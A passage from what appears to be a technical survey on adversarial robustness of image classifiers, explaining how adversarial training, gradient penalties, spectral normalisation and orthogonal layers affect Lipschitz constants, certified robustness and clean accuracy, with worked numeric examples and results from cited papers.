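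Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, estimated the local Lipschitz constant of a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial training with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack instead of PGD. The estimate fell 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29. The success rate of the C&W attack fell from 93.64% to 29.60%, but PGD, which was not used in training, still succeeded on 86.67% of images.

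Their comparison of different designs on CIFAR-10 includes another case where the constant predicts robustness poorly. A vision transformer had a slightly lower constant than a ResNet-18 (0.25 against 0.29), but the C&W attack succeeded on 39.39% of images for the transformer and only 22.97% for the ResNet. PGD also succeeded more often against the transformer. These tests used only 500 images, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap in C&W success is fairly large.

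Some recent evidence also suggests that networks become steeper as adversarial training continues. Asante and colleagues trained networks with PGD attacks on only part of each batch. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they divided the change in the logits between the image and a randomly altered copy by the distance between the two. The average ratio rose from 0.198 at epoch 8 to 0.266 at epoch 16, and the largest from 2.07 to 3.05. This agrees in direction with Liu and colleagues, but the evidence is indirect. The alterations include flipping, shifting and erasing parts of the picture, which usually change pixels by far more than 8/255, so the ratio is a poor measure of steepness within the attack budget. The ratio would also rise if the logits grew during training.

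None of these measurements covers the large networks at the top of RobustBench. Zhang, Li and colleagues left these models out partly because computing their Fisher information measure for hundreds of large networks would have taken too much computation. The sixteenfold reduction on CIFAR-10 comes from networks trained in 2020 on the original 50,000 images, and it may not hold for networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

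## Why does training on attacked inputs make a network smoother?

In a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the margin in proportion to the Lipschitz constant, so training on attacked inputs should reduce the constant even though it does not appear in the min-max objective. For a deep network this argument is only approximate, but a theorem from 2020 gives conditions under which a version of it is exact.

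### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and computes the score w·x + b. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the score's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, which is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, adversarial training of this classifier amounts to minimising the average of

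log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

A steeper score therefore means a higher attacked loss at the same clean margin. (The formula Goodfellow and colleagues printed leaves the label out of the attack, which would reward large weights in one of the two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor give the corrected form in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.)

In the earlier example, w = (3, 4) gives the point (0.2, 0.1) a margin of 1. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.7, to 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.554. The weights (5, 0) give the same point the same margin and clean loss, but their ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 5 instead of 7, so the same attack lowers the margin only to 0.5 and raises the loss only to 0.474. Adversarial training therefore favours the smoother classifier on this point, while ordinary training favours neither.

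The preference depends on the attacker's norm. Both weight vectors have an ℓ2 length of 5, so an ℓ2 attack would raise their losses equally. In general, the penalty is the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ when δ has length 1 in the attacker's norm. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) derives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial training objective that show this effect for linear classifiers.

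Making a classifier smoother in one norm can make it less robust to another kind of attack. The classifier with weights (5, 0) relies on a single input, and changing that input by 0.2 reaches the boundary. With weights (3, 4), an attacker who can change only one input must change it by 0.25. Galloway and colleagues found a similar weakness in a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. After FGSM training with ε = 0.25, it classified about 71% of images correctly under that attack, but setting a few pixels at the positions of its most extreme weights made it no better than chance. A classifier with ordinary training withstood this second attack.

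### How the penalty differs from weight decay

ℓ1 weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, with a fixed coefficient λ. It pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force λ, however well the classifier is doing. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the logarithm, and its pull on each weight is ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class on the attacked input. At an attacked margin of 0.3, that probability is 0.43 and the pull is 0.043, but the pull falls to about 0.000005 at a margin of 10.

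Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when the margin is large. On MNIST, they trained networks successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25. But ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer left the network with more than 5% training error even at a coefficient of 0.0025, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. ε and the weight decay coefficient are not directly comparable in a network with several layers, and the comparison rests on very few runs.

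Adversarial training does not cap the Lipschitz constant, because the penalty can fade. The point (0.2, 0.1) is 0.143 from the boundary in ℓ∞, so an attack with ε = 0.1 cannot change its prediction. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) lowers the attacked loss from 0.554 to 0.437, even though it doubles the Lipschitz constant to 14. With ε = 0.2, the attack crosses the boundary, and the same doubling raises the loss from 0.913 to 1.171. The attack therefore discourages steepness most at points where it can change the prediction. Even at ε = 0.1, the attack reduces the benefit of larger weights, because doubling them lowers the clean loss by 0.186 but the attacked loss by only 0.117.

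Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades in practice. The penalty can fade only if the classifier is confident and correct on attacked inputs, which is impossible when ε is larger than most inputs' distance to the decision boundary. When they trained their linear classifier with ε = 0.25, most of the training took place where the loss rises almost linearly as the margin falls. There the objective behaves like the clean loss plus ε‖w‖₁, which is weight decay. At ε = 0.5, training failed.

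This objection is fair for linear classifiers, and Galloway and colleagues conclude from it that weight decay is the sounder method. The objection is weaker for deep networks. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and still separate the images. A deep network can be flat near the images and steeper between them, so it can lower the attacked loss while keeping large margins.

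### From weights to input gradients

A deep network has no single weight vector w, but over a short distance its loss is nearly linear in the image. If g is the gradient of the loss at the clean image, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is then close to FGSM's, ε · sign(g), so

attacked loss ≈ clean loss + ε‖g‖₁

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general version, with the dual norm of g in place of ‖g‖₁. For small enough ε, training on attacked images is therefore the same as training on clean images with a penalty on the input gradient. In the linear example at ε = 0.1, the approximation gives an attacked loss of 0.502 instead of the true 0.554. The estimate is too low because cross-entropy curves upwards as the margin shrinks, even though the score is linear.

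Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained some with gradient penalties, some on one-step attacks and some on seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. The curves of accuracy and vulnerability nearly coincided, and across these methods a network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly. The test attack could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. The result is good evidence that the methods are equivalent for small perturbations, but it doesn't show that they remain so at 8/255.

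Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why ordinary networks are so steep to begin with. They proved that, for common designs, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient before training grows with the square root of the number of input values. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. At the largest size, the network receives 64 times as many input values but no new information, and the gradient norm should be about eight times larger. The growth persisted after ordinary training, but sufficiently strong PGD training removed it. Ordinary training therefore seems to keep much of the steepness that comes from the initial weights.

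At larger budgets, a gradient penalty falls further behind PGD training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compared the two on ImageNet using a Swin transformer, a network with smooth activation functions. A penalty on the gradient at clean images gave robust accuracies of 72.04%, 66.20% and 51.58% at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Training on three-step PGD attacks gave 72.46%, 67.38% and 56.12%. The gap grew from 0.4 to 4.5 points, as one would expect when the linear approximation gets worse with distance. (The PGD training used a budget of 4/255, so training at a smaller budget might have widened the gap there.)

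On a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the gradient penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely raised robust accuracy. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function made the penalty almost as effective as PGD training on the same network. The gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, which may make the penalty hard to optimise. But the evidence on gradient penalties is mixed, and *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports results competitive with adversarial training.

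A network can also have a small loss gradient without being smooth. In the linear example, multiplying the weights by ten raises the Lipschitz constant from 7 to 70 without moving the decision boundary. But the classifier becomes so confident at the clean point that the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient there falls from 1.88 to 0.003. For an attack with ε = 0.2, the first-order formula predicts a loss below 0.001, while the true attacked loss is 4.02. A gradient penalty would favour this change, but training on the attacked input would not, because it measures the loss where the attack ends.

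### PGD as power iteration

The gradient argument treats the attack as a single step. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann found that PGD's repeated steps closely resemble power iteration, a standard way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix.

To find the spectral norm of the Jacobian J, power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeats two updates:

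u ← Jv / ‖Jv‖₂

v ← Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖₂

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, then rescales v to length 1. As a result, v gradually turns toward the direction that J stretches most, and ‖Jv‖₂ approaches the spectral norm.

Suppose an ℓ2 attack tries to maximise the change in the logits, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂. A ReLU network is exactly linear in any region where no neuron switches on or off. If the whole ball of allowed perturbations is inside one such region, the logits change by Jδ, where J is the network's Jacobian at x. The gradient of ‖Jδ‖₂ with respect to δ is Jᵀu, where u is Jδ rescaled to length 1. The forward pass therefore multiplies δ by J, and the backward pass multiplies u by Jᵀ.

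A PGD step adds α times the rescaled gradient to δ and projects the result back into the ball. If α is enormous, the old δ hardly affects the sum, and the projection leaves a vector of length ε in the direction of Jᵀu. The new perturbation is therefore ε times the vector v that power iteration would produce. Once the iteration converges, the logits move by ε times the spectral norm of J. If training adds λ times this movement to the clean loss, it minimises the average of

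clean loss + λ · ε · ‖J‖₂

where ‖J‖₂ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training image. Since the network is linear throughout the ball, this is also its local Lipschitz constant there. In this idealised case, adversarial training is a direct penalty on the local Lipschitz constant at each training image.

The theorem also covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, with the spectral norm replaced by the operator norm for the chosen pair of norms. The operator norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector when one norm measures the input and the other measures the output. For some pairs, including the one in Yang and colleagues' empirical constant, computing it is NP-hard, so the iteration may stop short of the true maximum. The theorem still guarantees that the attack and the operator-norm method make the same updates, so both fall short in the same way.

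The equivalence requires three conditions:

1. The whole set of allowed perturbations around the image is inside one linear region.
2. The attack's step size tends to infinity.
3. The attack maximises a norm of the difference between the clean and the attacked logits.

Standard PGD training meets none of these conditions exactly, but missing the one on step size seems to matter least. Roth and colleagues used ten steps of ε/5, so each new perturbation kept much of the previous one. When they increased the step size, robust accuracy rose at first and then changed little, even at very large step sizes.

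Mądry and colleagues' attack departs further from the condition on the attack's loss. It maximises cross-entropy, so the vector u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct class, rather than the direction in which the logits have moved. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, u points along (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The attack lowers the correct logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities.

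With only two classes, this vector always points along (−1, 1). Every step within one linear region then has the same direction, and no power iteration takes place. The attack finds the steepest slope of the margin, while the theorem's attack finds the steepest slope of the logits in any direction. The margin is arguably the better target, because raising all the logits equally changes no prediction. With more classes, the direction can shift as one wrong class becomes more likely than the rest. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to cross-entropy training, though the two penalise closely related slopes. (TRADES is closer in form, but its measure of the difference between clean and attacked predictions isn't a norm of the logits.)

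Experiments suggest that the approximation is still useful. Roth and colleagues trained convolutional networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy attacks. Adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at the last hidden layer. In all the trained networks, the attacks pointed strongly along the directions with the largest singular values, though less strongly as ε grew. Explicitly penalising the Jacobian's spectral norm at the data points made networks about as robust as adversarial training did.

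### Smoother only near the data

The remaining condition, that the ball of perturbations fits inside one linear region, also fails in practice because some neurons switch on or off within the ball. The theorem is still a good approximation if the Jacobian changes little across the ball. To test this, Roth and colleagues perturbed test images in random and adversarial directions and measured how far the network's internal features departed from their linear approximation at the original image.

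The adversarially trained network stayed close to linear out to about the size of its training budget, even in the adversarial direction, while the ordinary network departed from linearity much more. Near the image, the largest singular value of the Jacobian became large in the ordinary network but stayed low in the adversarially trained one. The Jacobian at the image is thus a reasonable guide to how the adversarially trained network behaves across the whole ball, though this is partly a result of the training itself. Roth and colleagues left open how to extend the proof to perturbations that cross from one region to another, because the effect of each crossing depends on the particular weights and neurons involved.

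They also compared which neurons were on before and after adding random noise to an input. Adversarial training raised the share of neurons that stayed the same around test images, which indicates larger linear regions, but made no difference around inputs drawn at random from the whole pixel space. This pattern is expected from a penalty that acts only at the data, and helps explain how the empirical constant near test images can fall so far while bounds on the global constant stay high or rise.

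Some of the smoothing is lost even on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on training images but rose on test images, and that the difference was larger for images with more pixels. They concluded that smoothness generalises poorly from training images to test images, even with PGD training.

### Why one attack step is a poor substitute

Roth and colleagues argue that a single gradient step gives too little protection because one round of power iteration rarely finds the direction of greatest stretch. For example, suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 2, and the starting vector (0.1, 0.995) points almost entirely along the weaker direction. The matrix stretches this vector by a factor of 2.01. After one round the factor is only 2.06, so a penalty based on one round would mostly miss the direction of greatest stretch. After five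 rounds the factor is 2.98.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because one-step training often works well for a while. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM attacks at 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step found nearly the same maximum as many steps. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting.

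They traced it to the loss function no longer being close to linear around each image. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the box around the image. They measured linearity as the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box, which is 1 for a perfectly linear loss. An untrained ResNet-18 has a cosine of 0.85, so the loss is close to linear when one-step training begins. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the image then gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the box, and FGSM was no longer a useful attack.

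Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how this can happen in a much smaller network, which had a single convolutional layer of four filters and collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so even small random changes switched on many of its neurons. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

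Taking several steps prevents this at the usual budget because PGD recomputes the gradient inside the box. If the loss bends upwards somewhere away from the image, PGD has a good chance of finding the higher loss, and training then reduces it. Ten-step PGD training reached 50.48% robust accuracy at 8/255. To test whether the variety of the perturbations mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved each PGD perturbation to a corner of the box, where FGSM perturbations also lie. Accuracy was almost the same, at 50.64%, so the benefit comes from finding a better corner.

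Once one-step training has collapsed, minimising the training loss does little to restore robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy.

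The size of the budget matters because a loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. On CIFAR-10, one-step and multi-step training did about equally well up to 6/255. Adding a random start to the one-step attack delayed the collapse only until 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations shorter. When training was stopped before the collapse, FGSM without a random start reached 36.35% with the full step of 8/255 and 45.35% with a step of 7/255. FGSM with a random start reached 45.60%.

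One-step training can also work at larger budgets if another method keeps the loss close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for gradients that point in different directions within the box. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises departures from linearity for the same reason. PGD training keeps the loss close to linear as a by-product, without a separate penalty.

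In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 using the same ResNet-18 throughout, Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) measured 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain FGSM training and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. The FGSM score isn't zero because they kept the checkpoint with the best validation result. The best modified one-step methods reached about 50%, but not all of them did so reliably. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, had the highest one-step score on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights.

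## What does spectral normalisation do instead?

Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constant by rescaling each layer's weights during training, without attacking any images. The rescaling sets the layer's spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector, to a chosen value, usually 1. The product of these norms limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for training image generators, not as a defence. In these systems, one network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, so it stops learning if that gradient falls to zero, which can happen when the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly. Earlier methods controlled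 the discriminator's Lipschitz constant by penalising its gradient at sample images. This penalty had no direct effect away from the samples, and it kept acting in different places because the generated images changed throughout training. Spectral normalisation instead limits the discriminator's weights, which constrains it at all inputs at once.

### Power iteration on the weights

For a linear layer with weight matrix W and spectral norm σ(W), spectral normalisation uses W/σ(W) in place of W. Computing every singular value at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest one by power iteration. This is the same procedure that PGD resembles when it attacks a locally linear network, but here it runs on the weights instead of the Jacobian and needs no images:

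1. Before training, give each layer a random vector u.
2. At each training step, set v to Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. Then set u to Wv and rescale that to length 1.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as σ = uᵀWv.
4. Run the network with W/σ, and use the resulting gradient to update W.
5. Keep u as the starting vector for the next training step.

For example, suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Starting from u = (0.6, 0.8), the first round gives an estimate of 1.75, the second 1.98 and the third 2.00.

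One round per training step is enough because each update changes the weights only slightly. The vector u from the previous step is still almost right, so successive rounds refine the same estimate during training.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, point out that power iteration underestimates the norm until it has converged, so the rescaled layer's norm is slightly too large. In the example, dividing by 1.75 leaves a norm of 1.14. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but this does limited harm because the layer then stretches any mixture of the two directions by almost the same amount. Miyato and colleagues found that the norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Small errors still compound across layers, so seven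 norms of 1.05 multiply to 1.41.

The rescaling also changes what the layer learns. Doubling W doubles σ(W) and leaves the network unchanged, so training can't lower the loss just by enlarging a layer. Miyato and colleagues showed that this dependence of σ(W) on W adds a term to the gradient. When larger outputs from the layer would lower the loss, this term counteracts the update along the direction that the matrix already stretches most, which discourages the layer from relying on a single direction.

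### Fixing, capping and penalising the norm

Papers use similar names for three different methods. Miyato and colleagues fix each norm at 1. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, cap it at a chosen value β by using

W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

which changes nothing if the norm is already below β. Gouk and colleagues use the same cap. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add a penalty to the loss instead:

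(λ/2) · Σ σ(W)²

where the sum is over the layers and λ sets the strength. The table shows what each method does to two small layers. For the penalty, it shows one training step with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, ignoring the rest of the loss.

| Method | Layer with singular values 4 and 1 | Layer with singular values 0.5 and 0.2 | Limit on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing at 1 | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.4 | exactly 1 |
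| Capping at β = 1.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.2 | at most 1.6 |
| Penalty | 3.996 and 1 | 0.4995 and 0.2 | none |

Fixing each layer's spectral norm at a set value scales up any layer whose norm is below that value, while capping the norm leaves such a layer unchanged. Farnia and colleagues found that networks trained faster with the cap. A penalty on the spectral norm shrinks only the largest singular value, unlike weight decay, which shrinks all of them. But the penalty sets no limit on the norm, which settles where the penalty balances the rest of the loss. Multiplying the layers' norms after training still gives a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but nobody can choose that bound in advance.

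Yoshida and Miyato aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images rather than protect against attacks. They argued that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes in its training images, whereas a penalty on the weights should also reduce its sensitivity on images it has never seen. Gouk and colleagues had the same aim, and their ℓ2 cap gave higher clean accuracy than the penalty in each of their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

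### A limit at every input

The caps multiply from layer to layer, so the bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant depends on depth as well as on the cap. With each layer capped at 1.6, the bound is 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, for five layers and about 12,000 for twenty.

With a Lipschitz bound of 10.5, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 moves the logits by at most about 5.2. Any correct prediction with a margin above √2 · 10.5 · 0.5, or about 7.4, will therefore not change. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the attack is, and it also holds for photographs unlike the training data and for pure noise. PGD training gives no such guarantee. However, the bound is usually loose.

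The drawback is that the limit also applies where there are no data. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the output had to fall from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2, and PGD training allowed the network to be as steep as necessary in between. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its output by only 0.2 over that distance, a tenth of what the task requires. It can still put the two points on different sides of the boundary, but with much smaller margins.

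In practice, the cap can worsen the fit more than this reasoning suggests. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. Raising the cap let the networks fit first the slow wave and then the ripple as well. But with a cap of 1 on every layer, the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, although its slope never exceeds 1 and a network with that Lipschitz constant could in principle have fitted it. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the optimisation failed to find the right weights.

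### The convolution problem

A convolution slides a small kernel across the image and computes a weighted sum of each patch it covers. Yoshida and Miyato arranged the kernel's weights in a matrix with one row for each output channel and computed its spectral norm, as did Miyato and colleagues. This norm is the most the kernel can stretch a single patch. But the patches overlap, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs, and the whole convolution can stretch an image by much more than this norm.

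For example, suppose a 3 × 3 kernel with one input and one output channel has nine weights of 1/3. Its matrix is a single row of length √(9 · 1/9) = 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. If every pixel of an image is 0.1, each output away from the edges is 9 · 1/3 · 0.1 = 0.3, so the convolution roughly triples the image's length as a vector. This is the worst case for a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, because each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the squared length can grow by at most an extra factor of nine.

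Farnia and colleagues measured the error in a version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD. They normalised the kernels as Miyato and colleagues had done, with a cap of 1.6. The two kernels ended up with norms of 1.60, but the convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. A network that combined these two layers with three others at 1.6 would have a Lipschitz bound of about 236 instead of 10.5. The error also affected accuracy on attacked images, which was 100% in training and 55% in validation with normalised kernels, compared with 92% and 60% when the cap applied to the whole convolution.

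Miyato and colleagues noted that the norm depends on how the kernel moves across the image, but only by a fixed factor. These factors multiply across layers. Their CIFAR-10 discriminator has four layers with 3 × 3 kernels and stride 1, and three with 4 × 4 kernels and stride 2. The factor can be as large as 3 for each 3 × 3 layer and 2 for each 4 × 4 layer, so even with perfectly normalised kernels, the guaranteed bound is 3⁴ · 2³ = 648, not 1. This gap matters a great deal for a claim about robustness, though it may not matter for stabilising a discriminator.

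The remedy is to run power iteration on the whole convolution. Writing the convolution out as a matrix is impractical, since a layer that turns 64 channels of 32 × 32 values into another 64 would need about 4 billion entries. Gouk and colleagues instead apply the convolution where power iteration would multiply by W, and the transposed convolution where it would multiply by Wᵀ. Training already uses the transposed convolution to pass gradients backwards. This method automatically accounts for the edges of the image and the kernel's step size. Farnia and colleagues use it too, and it adds little to the training time.

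### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Batch normalisation can undo the cap completely. In a trained network, it subtracts a stored mean from each feature, divides by the feature's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the features, so a feature with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is scaled up tenfold. If a cap makes the previous layer's output ten times smaller, the standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller, and batch normalisation scales the output back to its original size.

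Gouk and colleagues therefore cap the batch normalisation layer too, by limiting γ. Farnia and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, which is simpler but may reduce accuracy. In Gouk and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a capped VGG19 network had 88.98% clean accuracy without batch normalisation and 93.25% with capped batch normalisation.

Residual connections loosen the Lipschitz bound. A residual block adds its input x to a function g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the block's constant is at most 1 + K. Even with K = 1, the bound doubles at every block and reaches about a million after twenty blocks. Lowering K tightens the bound, but the bound for each block never drops below 1.

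Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use a weighted average instead of a sum, which they took from earlier work. In a network with N blocks, each block computes

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x)

If g has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, however many blocks there are.

### Orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers

A layer with spectral norm 1 may still shrink most vectors. The first layer in the table above has singular values of 1 and 0.25 after normalisation. If the difference between a cat and a dog lies along the weaker direction, three such layers in a row make it 64 times smaller. This shrinks the margin, and because the Lipschitz bound is still 1, the certified radius shrinks too.

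An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it doesn't change the length of vectors. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for the linear layers alone, the product of the norms equals the norm of the product. Miyato and colleagues argued against pushing every singular value to 1 because it forces the discriminator to use features it would work better without. For certified classifiers, preserving the margin seems to matter more than discarding such features.

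The activation function must preserve length as well. A ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use MaxMin instead, which puts the larger feature in each pair first. It only reorders the numbers, so the length stays the same.

It is easy to make an ordinary linear layer orthogonal but harder to do the same for a convolution. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven designs, including these four:

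- **Cayley layers** start from a matrix A that changes sign when its rows and columns are exchanged, and compute (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The result is always orthogonal. For convolutions, the calculation is done on the image's frequencies.
- **Skew orthogonal convolutions** use the exponential of a convolution with the same sign property. The exact result is an infinite sum, so the program keeps five terms in training and twelve in testing.
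- **Almost orthogonal layers** rescale the weights using a formula that guarantees a norm of at most 1, so they don't depend on power iteration converging.
- **Convex potential layers** compute x − (2/σ(W)²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). They include a residual connection without loosening the bound.

The last design works because of the minus sign. A neuron's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the Jacobian of Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) has eigenvalues between 0 and σ(W)². Multiplying this Jacobian by 2/σ(W)² and subtracting it from the identity gives the layer's Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are between −1 and 1. Since the layer's Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most 1.

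Prach and colleagues gave every design the same basic architecture, without batch normalisation or separate residual connections, and up to 24 hours of training on one GPU. Skew orthogonal convolutions gave the best CIFAR-10 result, with 76.9% clean accuracy and 66.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. That budget is about 0.14, less than a third of the usual 0.5. Designs with a built-in residual connection generally did better. Prach and colleagues still recommended convex potential layers overall, because these layers were nearly as accurate and needed less computation.

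Larger networks of this type are now practical. Hu and colleagues removed convolutions and kept the weights orthogonal during updates, so they no longer needed power iteration. Their networks have billions of parameters and set new records for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

A guarantee of this kind also depends on correct code, as the kernel error showed. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) present *Orthogonium*, a library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers. They report that their tests found critical errors in existing implementations.

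### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Transformers are harder to bound because self-attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others, has no global Lipschitz constant. It weights the parts using products of vectors that both depend on the input, so it can become steeper without limit as the input grows. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) worked with a vision transformer that shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention. They computed an upper bound on its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant and reported the best certified robustness of any transformer at the time.

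Newhouse and colleagues kept attention but scaled it down so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 when its inputs have a norm of at most 1. For larger inputs, they bounded the size of the activations in each layer and computed the constant from those bounds. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales activations much as batch normalisation does, and constrained the weights throughout training.

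On a small Shakespeare dataset, a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Internet text was much harder. The table shows results for transformers with 145 million parameters.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
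|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, by spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 8, by soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16, by spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The soft cap lowers mainly the singular values that are too large, whereas spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix. It gave a slightly higher accuracy with a much lower bound, but neither bound is of any practical use. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ can't rule out a complete change in the output after even the smallest change to the input. The bound of 10 is meaningful, but it came with little more than half the standard transformer's accuracy. (These bounds use the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 bounds for image networks.)

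The true constants may be far lower. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. This suggests that the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows for, although small activations don't prove that the network's output changes slowly with its input.

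## Why does adversarial training cost clean accuracy, and must it?

Training on adversarial images usually makes networks less accurate on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 93.81% clean accuracy after standard training and 83.51% after PGD training, a loss of about 10 points. The loss was about 4 points on SVHN, about 3 on Restricted ImageNet, and negligible on MNIST.

*VanillaBench* gives the loss in clean accuracy for the models on RobustBench, most of which are newer. The first column of figures compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The second compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model of any design.

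| Dataset and budget | Mean loss against a similar design | Mean loss of the ten most robust against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 21.2 points |

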